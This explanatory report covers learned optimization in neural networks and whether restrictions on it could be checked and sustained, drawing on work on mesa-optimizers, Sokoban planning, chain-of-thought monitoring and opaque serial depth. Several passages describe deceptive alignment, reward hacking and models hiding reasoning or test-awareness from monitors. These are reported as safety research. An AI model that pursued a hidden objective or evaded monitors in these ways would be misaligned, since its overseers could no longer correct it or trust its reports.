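# Whether restrictions on learned optimization could survive competitive pressure

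## What learned optimization is and what restricting it would mean

Learned optimization is search or planning that a trained neural network carries out toward some objective when it runs. Developers don't program it in, but it can appear because training rewards good results and searching is a good way to get them. Some AI safety researchers think this is dangerous, since the network's objective may differ from the one its developers intended. One response is to build systems that never learn to search or plan, or that can do so only in text that people can read. Such systems would be worse at many tasks, so a developer who accepted the restriction would be at a disadvantage against developers who had not. How large a disadvantage a developer could sustain, and for how long, depends first on what the restriction forbids.

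### Networks that search

A neural network consists of a long list of numbers, called parameters, and fixed arithmetic that uses them to turn an input into an output. Training searches the possible parameter settings for ones that score well on an objective the developers chose. It scores the network's outputs, adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that improves the score, and repeats this many times. In reinforcement learning, the score is a reward for the results of the network's actions, such as winning a game.

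The search that training performs could find a network that itself searches. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the terms for this possibility. It defines an optimizer as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective explicitly represented inside the system. Behaviour alone doesn't show whether a system is an optimizer. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because its designer did the searching. The paper calls the training process the base optimizer and its objective the base objective. A trained network that is also an optimizer is a mesa-optimizer (from the Greek for "below", as the opposite of "meta"), and its objective is the mesa-objective. Researchers still disagree about what should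 count as an optimizer.

For example, one network could solve a maze by storing the sequence of turns to the exit. Another could store a general routine for finding a path through any maze and run it on the maze it is given. Only the second network is a mesa-optimizer, though both behave identically on the training maze.

In 2019 this was theory, and Hubinger and colleagues deliberately offered no demonstration. The best examples since then come from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Boxes cannot be pulled, so one careless push can make the level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bush, Chung and colleagues studied a network that had learned the game without a built-in planner or explicit model of the game. They could tell from its internal activity which way it was going to push each box, and they could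 steer it onto a different plan by altering that activity.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, then worked out much of the mechanism in a network of the same design. The network builds chains of future moves forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. When a chain runs into an obstacle, a negative signal travels back along it and erases the last few steps, so another route can form. Wiping the stored contents of the 59 channels that hold the plan cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while wiping the other 37 cut it by 10.5%. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) also traced look-ahead in a chess network to the fifth and seventh future moves.

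These networks each play a single game, and in Sokoban the plans lead to the targets, which was the goal of the training. So the studies show that search can arise without being designed in, but they don't show a network searching for the wrong thing.

### Why the objective may be wrong, and why training may favour search anyway

Suppose a network learns to run mazes in which every door happens to be red, with a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. Reaching a door and reaching something red earn the same reward in every training maze. If the network is then put in a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, it may navigate skilfully to a red object. It would still be competent but pursuing the wrong goal, whereas a network whose abilities had broken down would get lost. Hubinger and colleagues use the term "inner alignment problem" for the task of closing the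 gap between the base objective and the mesa-objective.

They also give reasons to expect a gap. Training data usually fit many objectives, most of them wrong, and a rough proxy often takes less computation than the real objective. They compare this to evolution, which selected humans for spreading their genes but produced creatures that care about food, company and avoiding pain. A child who cared only about genetic fitness would have to work out that a stubbed toe slightly lowers its chance of reproducing twenty years later. They offer this only as an evocative analogy. They worry most about deceptive alignment, in which a network has a different objective but models the one its training rewards and pursues it for the time being as a means to its own. Such a network would score well throughout training, for reasons that might stop applying afterwards.

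None of this would matter much if training rarely produced mesa-optimizers. Hubinger and colleagues argue that varied and complicated tasks make them more likely in two ways.

The first is generalization. They measure optimization in bits, one bit for each halving of the set of candidate policies. Training has P bits to spend, and the environment contains N kinds of situation, each needing its own policy. Bits spent on tuning ready-made responses get spread across all N situations. Bits of search that the network does at run time go entirely to the situation it is in. If it costs f(x) bits of training to produce a network capable of x bits of search, each situation receives

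(P − f(x)) / N + x

and training should favour whatever x makes this largest. Some invented numbers show the effect. Let P be 1,000, and let a network that can do 10 bits of search cost 500. With ten situations, ready-made responses win, 100 bits against 60. With a hundred situations, search wins, 15 against 10. The authors call this a toy model with questionable simplifications, and it is one, but the direction of the effect is plausible: the more varied the work, the better search pays.

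The other pressure toward learned optimization is compression. Training tends to produce simple solutions, and for a long enough maze, a general path-finding routine has a shorter description than the full list of turns. Training on one maze might therefore produce a network that can solve any maze. Training on human-written text may also favor learned optimization, since predicting what planners write could involve modelling how they plan, and a network could reuse that machinery to plan.

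There are also reasons to doubt that training will produce learned optimization. Training proceeds by small improvements, and half of a search algorithm may be useless, so training may never reach a complete one. Hubinger and colleagues also noted that developers in 2019 used vastly more computation to train models than to run them, which favoured responses tuned during training over search at run time. This second reason is much weaker now because developers train models specifically to work at length before they answer.

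### Thinking in text, and two ways to restrict it

Nearly all leading language models are transformers, which pass data through a fixed stack of layers to produce each word or piece of a word. A single pass allows only a limited number of reasoning steps. To reason further, the model writes an intermediate result, reads it back, and continues. This text is its chain of thought. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, compares it to writing down your working on a hard maths problem, and credits it with most of the advances in AI reasoning over the previous two years.

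A reasoning model is a language model that developers have trained, usually by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought before answering. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes this training as rewarding the final answer and leaving the text before it largely unsupervised. Training thus reinforces whatever habits of writing lead to right answers, such as trying an approach, noticing a mistake and going back. Bush and colleagues compared the self-correction of DeepSeek-R1, an early reasoning model, to the plan revision they had found in Sokoban. The comparison seems right, because a chain of thought is learned deliberation in written form.

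Learned search can therefore happen in the text or in the unwritten computation between one word and the next, so a restriction has two possible scopes.

The weaker restriction limits hidden reasoning. A model may reason at any length in readable text, but its unwritten computation must stay short. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) calls the length of the longest unwritten stretch "opaque serial depth". The argument for the restriction is that a transformer must pass any sufficiently long chain of reasoning through its text, where a monitor (usually another AI system) can read it. Korbak and colleagues report that models exploiting flaws in their training often write something like "Let's hack" first. They also acknowledge that the text is an incomplete record, that harmless-looking text can accompany hidden reasoning,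 and that some dangerous acts may need little reasoning. The benefit could also be lost through a design change such as recurrent depth, which sends data through the same layers several times before the model writes anything.

The stronger restriction is a ban on deliberation, under which developers do not train a model to search or plan at all, whether in text or internally. The weaker restriction, a limit on hidden reasoning, permits most of what this ban forbids. For example, it allows a model to write ten pages of plans in plain English before acting.

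The limit allows a mesa-optimizer to exist, in the hope that people can read its reasoning, and the ban is meant to keep one from forming. A developer who obeys the limit gives up whatever advantage hidden reasoning has over written reasoning, while one who obeys the ban gives up nearly everything that reasoning models added.

Several design choices would move a system toward one rule or the other:

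- Shallow networks, or a training penalty on computation time, leave less room for internal search. The penalty can backfire, Hubinger and colleagues warn, because a mesa-optimizer that emerges anyway will tend toward a crude proxy objective, which is quicker to compute.
- Networks without memory cannot carry a half-finished plan from one step to the next, as the Sokoban network does.
- Narrow training tasks reduce the variety that makes search pay. A developer would build many specialized services in place of one general system.
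- A hand-written search program, like the tree search in game-playing systems, can do the searching while the network only scores the options. Developers then have a more direct hold on the objective, though the learned scores may still mislead in unfamiliar situations.
- Short training episodes, and no reinforcement learning on long tasks, mean that planning far ahead earns the network little or nothing during training.

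None of these guarantees that a model contains no learned search. A language model uses the text it writes as memory, so a strict rule against memory would rule out chain of thought and amount to the ban.

### The cost, and what a lasting restriction needs

The argument for expecting mesa-optimizers also implies that doing without them reduces performance. If training favors search because it performs better on varied tasks, a network without search performs worse on those tasks. This loss is the capability penalty. It is one kind of alignment tax, a broader term for any added burden of making an AI system safe. In a 2019 talk quoted in Wiktionary's *alignment tax* entry, alignment researcher Paul Christiano used the phrase for the "cost that I incur if I insist on alignment". He credited the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky.

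Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, divides the alignment tax into three kinds in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. A performance tax is a loss of ability compared with an unaligned model. Leike suggests measuring it by the extra run-time computation needed to make up the loss. If the safer model must always produce two answers and keep the better one, the tax is 100%. A development tax is the added effort and expense of alignment. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, he guesses this was 5–20% of what it had cost to develop the underlying model, GPT-3. A time-to-deployment tax is the delay alignment causes. Aligning GPT-3 took about nine months, but the same process took about three by the time Leike wrote.

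Restrictions on learned optimization mainly affect performance, and that loss is hard to measure in Leike's unit, extra computation. A model usually turns extra computation into better answers by thinking for longer. A ban on deliberation rules that out, leaving cruder methods such as sampling many answers and picking one. Some of the lost performance may be impossible to recover with any amount of computation.

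How large a performance tax is acceptable depends on whether the AI system competes for customers. Leike thinks even a 10% tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, because customers can switch providers so easily. For systems that do alignment research and don't compete for customers, he thinks a tenfold or even hundredfold tax could be acceptable. These are one researcher's judgments, not measurements. The tax can also be negative. People preferred a small InstructGPT model to a GPT-3 model more than a hundred times its size, because the smaller model was trained to help them.

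LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* summarizes two responses that Christiano distinguishes. Developers and governments can find the will to accept the tax, or researchers can reduce it by improving methods that are easy to align or making existing methods easier to align. Reducing the tax is harder when the safety measure is to leave an ability out. Hand-written search and narrow services might recover part of the loss, but someone would have to bear the rest for as long as the restriction stands.

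For such a restriction to last, compliance has to be checkable. Hubinger and colleagues conceded in 2019 that it would be hard to tell whether a given model was an optimizer, because there was no general and precise definition of one and little ability to see inside networks. Opaque serial depth is easier to check. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026), from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, proposes a version of the measure that an inspector could apply before training, using the architecture, training recipe and deployment plan. The penalty from the restriction also has to be bearable for the particular developer and use. Rivals have to comply as well, which calls for a common rule. Leike expects that companies in a highly competitive market cannot bear a significant tax unless someone enforces the standard on all of them.

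The restriction must also be hard to undo. Ordinary further training does not change Redwood's measure, so a customer who fine-tunes a shallow model still has a shallow model. But a ban on deliberation has no such built-in protection. If a modest amount of further training, perhaps on the written reasoning of an unrestricted model, can teach a restricted model to plan, the ban will restrict only people who are willing to obey it.

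## Defining and checking the absence of learned optimization

To check a developer's claim that a trained network contains no learned search, an inspector can run the network on any input, read every parameter and go through the training records. Whether that is enough depends on which restriction the developer has accepted. An inspector can check a limit on hidden reasoning fairly well, using a count that comes from the network's design. Nobody has a comparable check for a ban on deliberation, partly because researchers disagree about what such a ban would forbid.

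### What counts as an optimizer

"Risks from Learned Optimization" (Hubinger et al.) defines an optimizer by the algorithm it runs, an internal search that scores options against an explicit objective. A network's behaviour is only indirect evidence of its algorithm, so behavioural tests can expose a search but can't certify that there isn't one. If a network solves thousands of mazes it has never seen, an inspector can rule out a stored list of turns. If it fails, she learns much less, because its search may be weak or may start only on some other kind of problem.

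A lookup table is the extreme case of competence without search. It lists the right output for every possible input, so using it takes no deliberation, though someone had to fill it in. A table covering every 100-bit input would need about 10³⁰ rows, so lookup tables can't explain much competence in practice. Real networks mostly rely on heuristics, rules of thumb that training selected because they usually work. Hubinger and colleagues put plants in this category because evolution optimized them, but they aren't trying to achieve anything.

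There is no sharp boundary between heuristics and search, though. Gemma 3 1B, a small open model from Google, scores 262,144 possible tokens (words or pieces of words) each time it writes one. Scoring a set of options could literally count as search, but nobody wants to forbid this, so a workable ban needs a threshold, such as how many steps ahead a network may look. Any threshold will be somewhat arbitrary. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) tried to predict upcoming tokens from the internal state of language models partway through a chain of thought. The right token was among the top five guesses more than half the time for the next two positions, and accuracy fell from there. Longer foresight appeared only on tasks whose reasoning follows a regular pattern. A model with some idea of its next two tokens is looking ahead, but that is hardly what a rule against planning would be meant to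 prevent.

A definition that requires an explicit objective is also hard to apply. Taufeeque and colleagues concluded in 2025 that their Sokoban network is a mesa-optimizer, and that it settles whether mesa-optimizers exist. The network's objective differs slightly from the one used in training. The training reward subtracted 0.1 for every move, but the activity that holds the network's plan does not record the plan's length. The network still favours short routes, because its chains of moves grow a few squares at a time and the shorter chain usually connects first. This preference is a side effect of the mechanism and is not explicitly represented, so a developer's lawyer could argue that the network does not meet the definition. Hubinger and colleagues wrote in a footnote that search might be neither necessary nor sufficient for what they feared, the coherent pursuit of an unsafe objective.

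Other definitions don't require looking inside the system. In *The Ground of Optimization* (2020), alignment researcher Alex Flint defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move toward a small set of target states from a much larger set of starting states, and keeps doing so when disturbed. An inspector could test for this by starting the system in many different states, interfering with it, and seeing where it ends up. But the definition also covers a ball that rolls to the bottom of a valley, and it would cover a Sokoban player that ran entirely on reflexes, provided it solved most levels. Customers pay for reliable success from varied starting points, so a ban based on this definition would forbid a lot of useful software.

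The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a still looser standard, the intentional stance, which treats a system as having beliefs and desires whenever doing so is a good way to predict it. Someone playing against a chess computer does better by assuming that it wants to win than by tracing its circuits. An inspector could apply this standard by comparing two forecasts of a network's actions, one based on a supposed goal and one based on its past habits. The result would be a matter of degree and would depend on how good the second forecast was. Hubinger and colleagues discuss a similar idea, the "behavioral objective" that an observer would infer from what a system does. Even a bottle cap has a trivial one, to behave like a bottle cap, so having a behavioral objective doesn't show that a system is an optimizer.

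Both of these definitions are easier to apply than the internal one, but both would miss the case that motivates the proposed ban, a deceptively aligned network. Such a network would look like a system with the approved goal in every test, so an inspector would have to examine its internals to find out which goal its search uses.

### What researchers have found inside networks

Researchers who look for planning use working definitions. Bush and colleagues required that their Sokoban network form plans, that it evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and that the plans influence its actions.

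They first guessed that the network might store a plan by representing, for each square of the board, the direction in which it would next push a box off that square. They trained a probe, a very simple classifier with 160 parameters, to read this direction from the network's internal activity at the square. The probe did far better than one given only the board.

The network might not use a plan that a probe can read from its activity, so the researchers also tried changing the plan. They built 200 levels in which the player could take a short route or a long one, and added the probe's pattern for the long route to the network's activity. Adding it at the last of the network's three layers made the player take the long route 98.8% of the time, compared with 27.8% for random patterns of similar size. For routes along which the player pushed a box, the figures were 80.6% and 4.1%. The plans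 also improved when the researchers made the network wait five steps before its first move, as one would expect if it were running a search.

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) studied a network of the same design with 1.29 million parameters. Their probe predicted box movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. The network sometimes walks in circles before it makes an irreversible push. Its stored plan changes 60% faster during these detours than at other times, so the circling seems to give it extra computation.

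In 2024, Erik Jenner and colleagues reported look-ahead in a chess-playing network, but Bush and colleagues point out that the work did not investigate a wider capacity to plan.

The best-known case in a language model comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, in which Anthropic researchers traced the internal workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025. When the model wrote rhyming couplets, candidates for the final word of the second line were active before it began that line. When the researchers suppressed a candidate or replaced it with another word, the model wrote a different line that led to a different ending. The model, which predates Anthropic's first reasoning models, was planning perhaps ten words ahead, and none of this planning appears in the text it wrote.

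### Why finding nothing proves little

Each of these discoveries required finding only one mechanism in one kind of situation. To certify that a network does no search, an inspector would have to rule out every mechanism that could perform it in any situation, including ones nobody thought to examine.

In 2024 Taufeeque and colleagues looked carefully for search in a network that plays Sokoban and did not find it. They distinguished between a plan, which is a sequence of future actions, and a search, which generates several plans, evaluates them and picks the best. They were confident that the network had plans and reported, with low confidence, that it did not search. They had looked for an internal estimate of each plan's value and found none, and the network's thinking time was unrelated to the effort that a standard search algorithm needed on the same levels.

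A year later Taufeeque and colleagues studied the same network's weights directly. They found the mechanism that builds and prunes routes, and another that lets competing routes suppress each other until one wins. They also found the value estimate, in the same activity that stores the routes. An inspector who had relied on the first paper to certify that the network had no learned optimization would have been wrong, at least by the standards of the second.

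Even the second account is incomplete, because the researchers could not label 21 of the network's 96 channels. That network plays one game and has 1.29 million parameters, whereas the largest language models have trillions.

Having to guess how a model represents its plans may be a bigger obstacle than scale. Bush and colleagues knew what to probe for because a plan in Sokoban is naturally a set of arrows on the board's squares. A language model planning how to win over a customer has no board, so an inspector has less to guide her guess. If the model represents its plan in a form she hasn't imagined, her probes will find nothing. Tracing how the model produced a single answer doesn't help much either. Taufeeque and colleagues note that Anthropic's explanations of Claude 3.5 Haiku hold only for the particular prompt, whereas an analysis of the weights applies to every input.

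Certifying that a network contains no learned optimization would therefore require a nearly complete account of what it computes, and the largest teams no longer make that their main aim. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's turn from ambitious reverse-engineering toward problems where researchers can measure progress. Anthropic's team later made a similar change. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote on December 3 that the team had moved from trying to fully understand networks' mechanisms to work likely to help with safety within about 18 months, partly because models now do more of their thinking without writing it down.

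*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer tool that turns a model's internal activity into prose. One copy of the model learns to describe a snapshot of its activity in words, and a second copy learns to rebuild the snapshot from the description. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. The tool would be useful to an inspector, but it is better suited to detecting planning than to ruling it out. Training rewards the pair for accurate rebuilding, not directly for true or complete descriptions, so a description that leaves out planning is weak evidence that there was none. Lindsey does not yet consider such tools reliable enough to serve as the primary line of defence.

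Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field misread its early evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts together, and that researchers can now understand most neurons in models of up to trillions of parameters. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) add in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that neurons are mostly inactive, have short descriptions and fire predictably. All of them work at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and Cammarata calls the claim a working hypothesis. If it holds up, inspection will get much easier. But researchers could know what each neuron responds to without knowing which algorithms the neurons carry out together, and a planner could still exist among the neurons they don't understand.

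### Counting depth instead

Since an inspector can't establish what a network does internally, she might settle for an upper limit on how much it could do, such as its opaque serial depth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues took the idea from complexity theory. A computation's depth is the length of its longest chain of simple operations in which each has to wait for the one before. Each operation takes at most two numbers, and any number of operations can run at the same time. Adding eight numbers takes seven additions but has a depth of only three, because a machine can add four pairs at once, then two pairs, then the last pair. A sum of n numbers has a depth of log₂ n, rounded up.

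The worked example is a tiny network with one input, one output and two hidden layers of four units each. The first layer multiplies the input by its weights (1) and applies a simple function (1), for a depth of 2. The second layer multiplies (1), adds four numbers (2) and applies the function (1), for a depth of 4. The output unit multiplies (1) and adds (2), for a depth of 3. The network's total depth is 9.

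For a language model, the depth count restarts at every token the model writes, because people can read each token. Ten pages of written reasoning are therefore no deeper than one word produced at the same position. Depth is defined as the depth of the shallowest circuit that computes the same function as the network. The definition excludes circuits of enormous size, since otherwise a giant lookup table would make every network look shallow. Nobody can find the shallowest circuit in practice, but any circuit that meets these conditions gives an upper bound, which is enough for an inspector to enforce a maximum. Brown-Cohen and colleagues published a calculator that produces an upper bound from the network's code in seconds, about 28% above the one they got by hand.

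The link between network depth and planning is theoretical. If some widely believed conjectures are true, no circuit of very low depth can solve the general problem of planning in an environment where actions have uncertain results. A shallow network should therefore struggle to do much planning in a single pass. This result describes how difficulty grows with problem size, so it does not give a specific depth below which a network cannot plan.

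What counts as readable is a matter for judgment, and Redwood Research proposed a specific rule in September 2026. A point in the computation counts as readable text if it meets these conditions:

- The model's initial training taught it to produce material there that people can understand. Code, data files and images all qualify, and so does the output of other models that meet the rule.
- The model can output only symbols that got their meaning from that training, or that have a clear meaning of their own, such as a marker for the end of a text.
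- The developer has not altered the model so that the symbols carry some other kind of data, such as an encoded copy of its internal activity.

The second condition excludes latent reasoning, in which a model feeds its internal state back into itself instead of a written word. Redwood also rules out training that adjusts the text as if it were continuous numbers, because this would tend to turn words into a private code.

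For a standard transformer, Redwood gives an approximate formula:

depth ≈ layers × (4⌈log₂ width⌉ + ⌈log₂ context length⌉ + 17)

The brackets mean rounding up. The width is how many numbers the network uses to represent each token, and the context length is how many tokens it can take into account. The logarithms appear because nearly all the depth comes from large sums. The 17 is the sum of 7 for a typical attention component, which sums over 128 numbers, 2 for an inner layer four times as wide as the rest, and 8 for everything else.

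In a model with 60 layers, a width of 8,192 and a context of 131,072 tokens, the base-2 logarithms of the width and context are 13 and 17. Each layer therefore adds 52 + 17 + 17 = 86 to the depth, for a total of 60 × 86 = 5,160. The table shows what happens when the developer changes the design.

| Change to the model | Depth |
|---|---|
| None | 5,160 |
| 1,000 tokens of written reasoning, within the same context | 5,160 |
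| Context eight times as long | 5,340 |
| Width doubled | 5,400 |
| Layers doubled | 10,320 |
| All layers run four times per token (recurrent depth) | 20,640 |
| 1,000 steps of latent reasoning | 5,160,000 |

The measure is appealing because a cap at twice today's maximum depth would immediately exclude extensive latent reasoning while leaving several years of normal scaling unaffected. Redwood knows of no open chain-of-thought model deeper than about 17,000, and a thousand latent steps, as in the last row, would make this mid-sized model about 300 times deeper than that. Redwood estimates that if training computation keeps growing fivefold each year, depth will grow by a factor of about 1.22 a year, doubling every three or four years.

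Recurrent depth is harder to police because developers can add it in small amounts. A developer could replace 120 layers with 60 that run twice and keep the same depth, or run them three times and increase it by half. OpenAI's chief scientist says the depth of GPT-6 Astra, the company's frontier model, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. A cap would have to be precise to catch a difference of that size.

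A precise depth figure requires an agreed way of counting. For Gemma 3 1B, with 26 layers, a width of 1,152 and a context of 32,768, the formula gives 1,976, and Redwood's detailed calculation gives 1,954. Brown-Cohen and colleagues got 4,490 for the same model. Their result is higher because they allow less work in each operation, not because either count is wrong. Redwood suggests that a developer with a secret architecture should report its depth as a multiple of a public model's, with both counted the same way.

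### What a depth limit lets through

A depth limit by design does not restrict planning in text, so a model with a depth of 5,160 could pass and then write out a detailed plan for deceiving its users. The depth figure is therefore close to useless for a ban on deliberation.

A low depth count also doesn't rule out planning inside a single pass. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose its rhymes without any latent reasoning. The Sokoban network runs only nine layers of computation before each move, though it carries its plan from one move to the next, and a strict count would include the computation from earlier moves. Developers can also train a model to do several steps of reasoning in one pass instead of writing them out, which Redwood confirms leaves the depth unchanged. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.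 Training alone could produce such a gain, and it wouldn't show up in a depth count.

A chain of thought can also become unreadable, because reinforcement learning sometimes pushes it toward odd abbreviations or mixtures of languages. Redwood's rule still counts this garbled text as text, so that an inspector can decide before training begins. Redwood considered requiring legible reasoning but weakly opposes it, because developers would then have a reason to train the text to look like clean English, and a model could learn to write clean English that had less to do with its actual reasoning. Leaving out a legibility requirement seems right for a number that developers can know in advance, but somebody else would then have to check whether the text is legible.

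Redwood also admits some clear classification errors. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open model, gets a very high depth because each of its 61 layers performs two small balancing routines that take about 100 steps apiece, or 12,200 in all. Each routine handles 16 numbers and contains nothing learned, so it can't contain hidden reasoning. Without these routines, the longest path would be 25% shorter. Redwood calls this a flaw in its definition and would make an exception for it. Kimi-K3, another open model, is a harder case because its high score comes from an unusual kind of attention that does allow somewhat more hidden computation, though probably not as much as the score implies.

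If many models with latent reasoning exchanged internal states directly instead of through text, the longest chain might be hardly longer than for one such model running for the same time, but the total unreadable computation would be far greater. Redwood proposes a second measure for this case, the most computation that any system performs without passing through readable text.

These are reasons to treat the count as one piece of evidence. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* recommends it as a complement to direct tests of whether people can monitor a model's reasoning, and asks developers to report it. The count would work best against large architectural changes, where a twofold error hardly matters.

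### Testing ability, or regulating training

An inspector could also measure hidden reasoning directly, by giving the model hard problems and making it answer at once with no chain of thought. Researchers have begun estimating how long a task frontier models can complete this way. Such a test better matches the purpose of the limit, because it would detect folded reasoning without flagging DeepSeek's harmless arithmetic.

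It is hard to get the model to show what it can do. A model told to answer immediately may do badly because it isn't trying or because it is hiding an ability. The inspector could fine-tune it to answer without written reasoning, but too much fine-tuning may teach it a new ability. Redwood sees no standard way to balance these risks. The test also comes late, after the developer has paid for the training run and has a strong incentive to contest the result. A depth limit can be checked from the model's design before training. The two would work well together. The depth count would determine which models a developer may train, and the ability test would help inspectors check whether a permitted model does more reasoning without writing it down than its depth suggested.

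The remaining option is to write rules about training. To limit hidden reasoning, a rule might forbid training that passes adjustments backward through the model's written tokens, which is how developers usually teach latent reasoning. Redwood likes this as part of a definition but not as the whole of one, since a developer could find a new way to update a model that the rule doesn't name. Another rule would cap how much information a model may pass from one step to the next. This rule is almost fully formal, but it would allow models that reason in short, meaningless symbols, and it needs awkward exceptions for routinely storing intermediate results to save computation.

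An inspector enforcing a ban on deliberation can probably check only how a network was trained, at least at present. She can't tell whether a finished network searches, but if the records are honest, she can tell whether the developer used reinforcement learning on long tasks or trained the network on another model's written reasoning. A statute or treaty could name those practices without first defining an optimizer.

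The drawback is that such a rule restricts how a network is trained but not what the training produces. Hubinger and colleagues expected that imitating human text might be enough to produce some planning, which is more plausible now that a model has been found to plan its rhymes a line ahead. A developer could follow every rule about training and still release a network that plans, without the developer or the inspector knowing.

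## How the capability penalty grows with the length of the task

A rule about training is likely to make a network worse at its work, whether or not it stops the network from planning. On a task of one or two steps, such as answering a factual question, the loss may be too small to notice. But AI agents now take on tasks with hundreds or thousands of steps, where a slightly higher chance of error at each step can determine whether the agent finishes.

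### Small errors over many steps

Suppose that a model gets each step of a task right with probability p, and that a single mistake ruins the task. The model completes t steps with probability pᵗ. Setting this to one half gives H, the number of steps the model completes half the time:

H = ln 0.5 / ln p

H is about 69 steps when p is 0.99 and about 693 when p is 0.999. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to argue that tests on short tasks understate progress. Such tests would understate a capability penalty for the same reason. The table shows the effect of a restriction that lowers a model's accuracy per step from 99.9% to 99%.

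| Steps in the task | Unrestricted model succeeds | Restricted model succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 99.0% |
| 10 | 99.0% | 90.4% |
| 100 | 90.5% | 36.6% |
| 1,000 | 36.8% | 0.004% |

The restriction lowers the success rate by less than one percentage point on a single-step task and by 54 points on a hundred-step task. At a thousand steps the gap is smaller, but only because the unrestricted model usually fails too. At any given success rate, the restricted model can handle tasks about a tenth as long. In this simple mathematical model, then, a restriction divides the achievable task length by a constant, while the drop in success rate depends heavily on the length of the tasks tested.

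Real tasks differ from the model in ways that mostly make the penalty harder to predict. One difference is that agents can correct their mistakes. A coding agent with 99% accuracy that runs tests after each step and catches nine in ten of its errors does as well as an agent with 99.9% accuracy that catches none. This could increase the penalty from a ban on deliberation, because reasoning training reinforces habits such as noticing a mistake and going back. If the unrestricted model is 99.9% accurate and catches nine in ten errors, its horizon is about 6,900 steps, a hundred times the 69 steps of a restricted model that is 99% accurate and catches none.

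Steps also differ in difficulty. A task might consist of 200 easy steps and one hard inference, and a model that can't make the inference will fail however reliable it is on the rest. Longer tasks are more likely to contain such a step. A restriction that removes an ability completely could therefore reduce success on long tasks much more than its average effect on accuracy suggests.

### What a transformer can work out without writing

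Some steps may be mathematically impossible for a restricted model. A transformer has the same number of layers however long its input is. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) explain in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* that a transformer that answers immediately can therefore solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, roughly those that a circuit of fixed depth can solve at any input size. If some standard conjectures are true, TC⁰ excludes some problems that sound easy. One is deciding, from a list of direct train services, whether a passenger can get from one station to another with any number of changes. Another is following a machine with a few internal states through a long series of inputs.

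How much a chain of thought helps depends on how the number of written steps grows with the length of the input, n:

- If the number of steps grows with the logarithm of n, which means about 17 steps for an input of 100,000 tokens, the model gains little. It still can't solve the train problem in general.
- If the number of steps grows in proportion to n, the model can follow any finite-state machine.
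- If it grows as a power of n, the model can solve exactly the problems in the class P, those that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. A number of steps proportional to n² is enough for the train problem.

These results show that suitable parameters exist for a slightly idealized transformer. Training may not find them.

Recurrent depth, which means repeating a block of layers, is another way past the limit. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) prove in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* that a transformer can solve the train problem this way, with a number of repeats that grows only logarithmically with the number of stations. The network starts with every pair of stations that has a direct service. The first round joins services that share a station, which gives every pair within two services of each other. The second round joins those routes to cover pairs within four services, and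 the third covers pairs within eight. Seven rounds are enough for 128 stations.

A model that reasons in text needs more than a logarithmic number of steps to solve the train problem, so in theory a limit on hidden reasoning increases the time and computation required. A model that can write as much as it likes can still solve that problem, and it can also solve problems in P that a model probably can't solve with a logarithmic number of loops.

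A ban on deliberation could reduce capability more, since a model that can't write out its working has only its fixed stack of layers to compute with. How much this matters in practice depends on the size of the problem. The looping method also works in an ordinary transformer with 18 + 2⌈log₂ n⌉ layers, where n is now the number of stations, so 32 layers can handle 128 stations and 80 layers can handle 2.1 billion. But the method also needs n³ blank tokens as working space, which is about two million tokens for 128 stations and about 10²⁸ for 2.1 billion, so the 80-layer figure overstates what is practical. Still, a network of fixed depth can solve many problems of ordinary size.

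Merrill and Sabharwal also tested whether training finds such solutions. They trained transformers to keep track of five objects through a series of shuffles, and recorded the longest series on which each network was at least 95% accurate. Doubling the length of that series took about 4.8 more layers. Doubling a network's width lengthened the series by only about seven shuffles. On problems like this one, a developer who has to keep a network shallow can't compensate by making it wider.

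### Long goals and world models

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent that can pursue many different goals, and is good enough at those with several stages, has learned a world model, whatever its design or training. A world model here means an estimate of how likely each action is to lead from any given state to any other.

Suppose an agent can pursue any goal made up of at most n subgoals in order, and its chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible. An observer who sees only how the agent responds to different goals can then work out the probability P of any transition, with an error of at most

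√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For a transition with a true probability of 0.5 and an agent with δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.24 when the goal depth n is 11, 0.07 when n is 101 and 0.02 when n is 1,001. Making the goals a hundred times as deep therefore cuts the maximum error to about a tenth. Even an agent that usually fails must contain an accurate world model if its goals are deep enough. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that only aims at the next state needs no world model.

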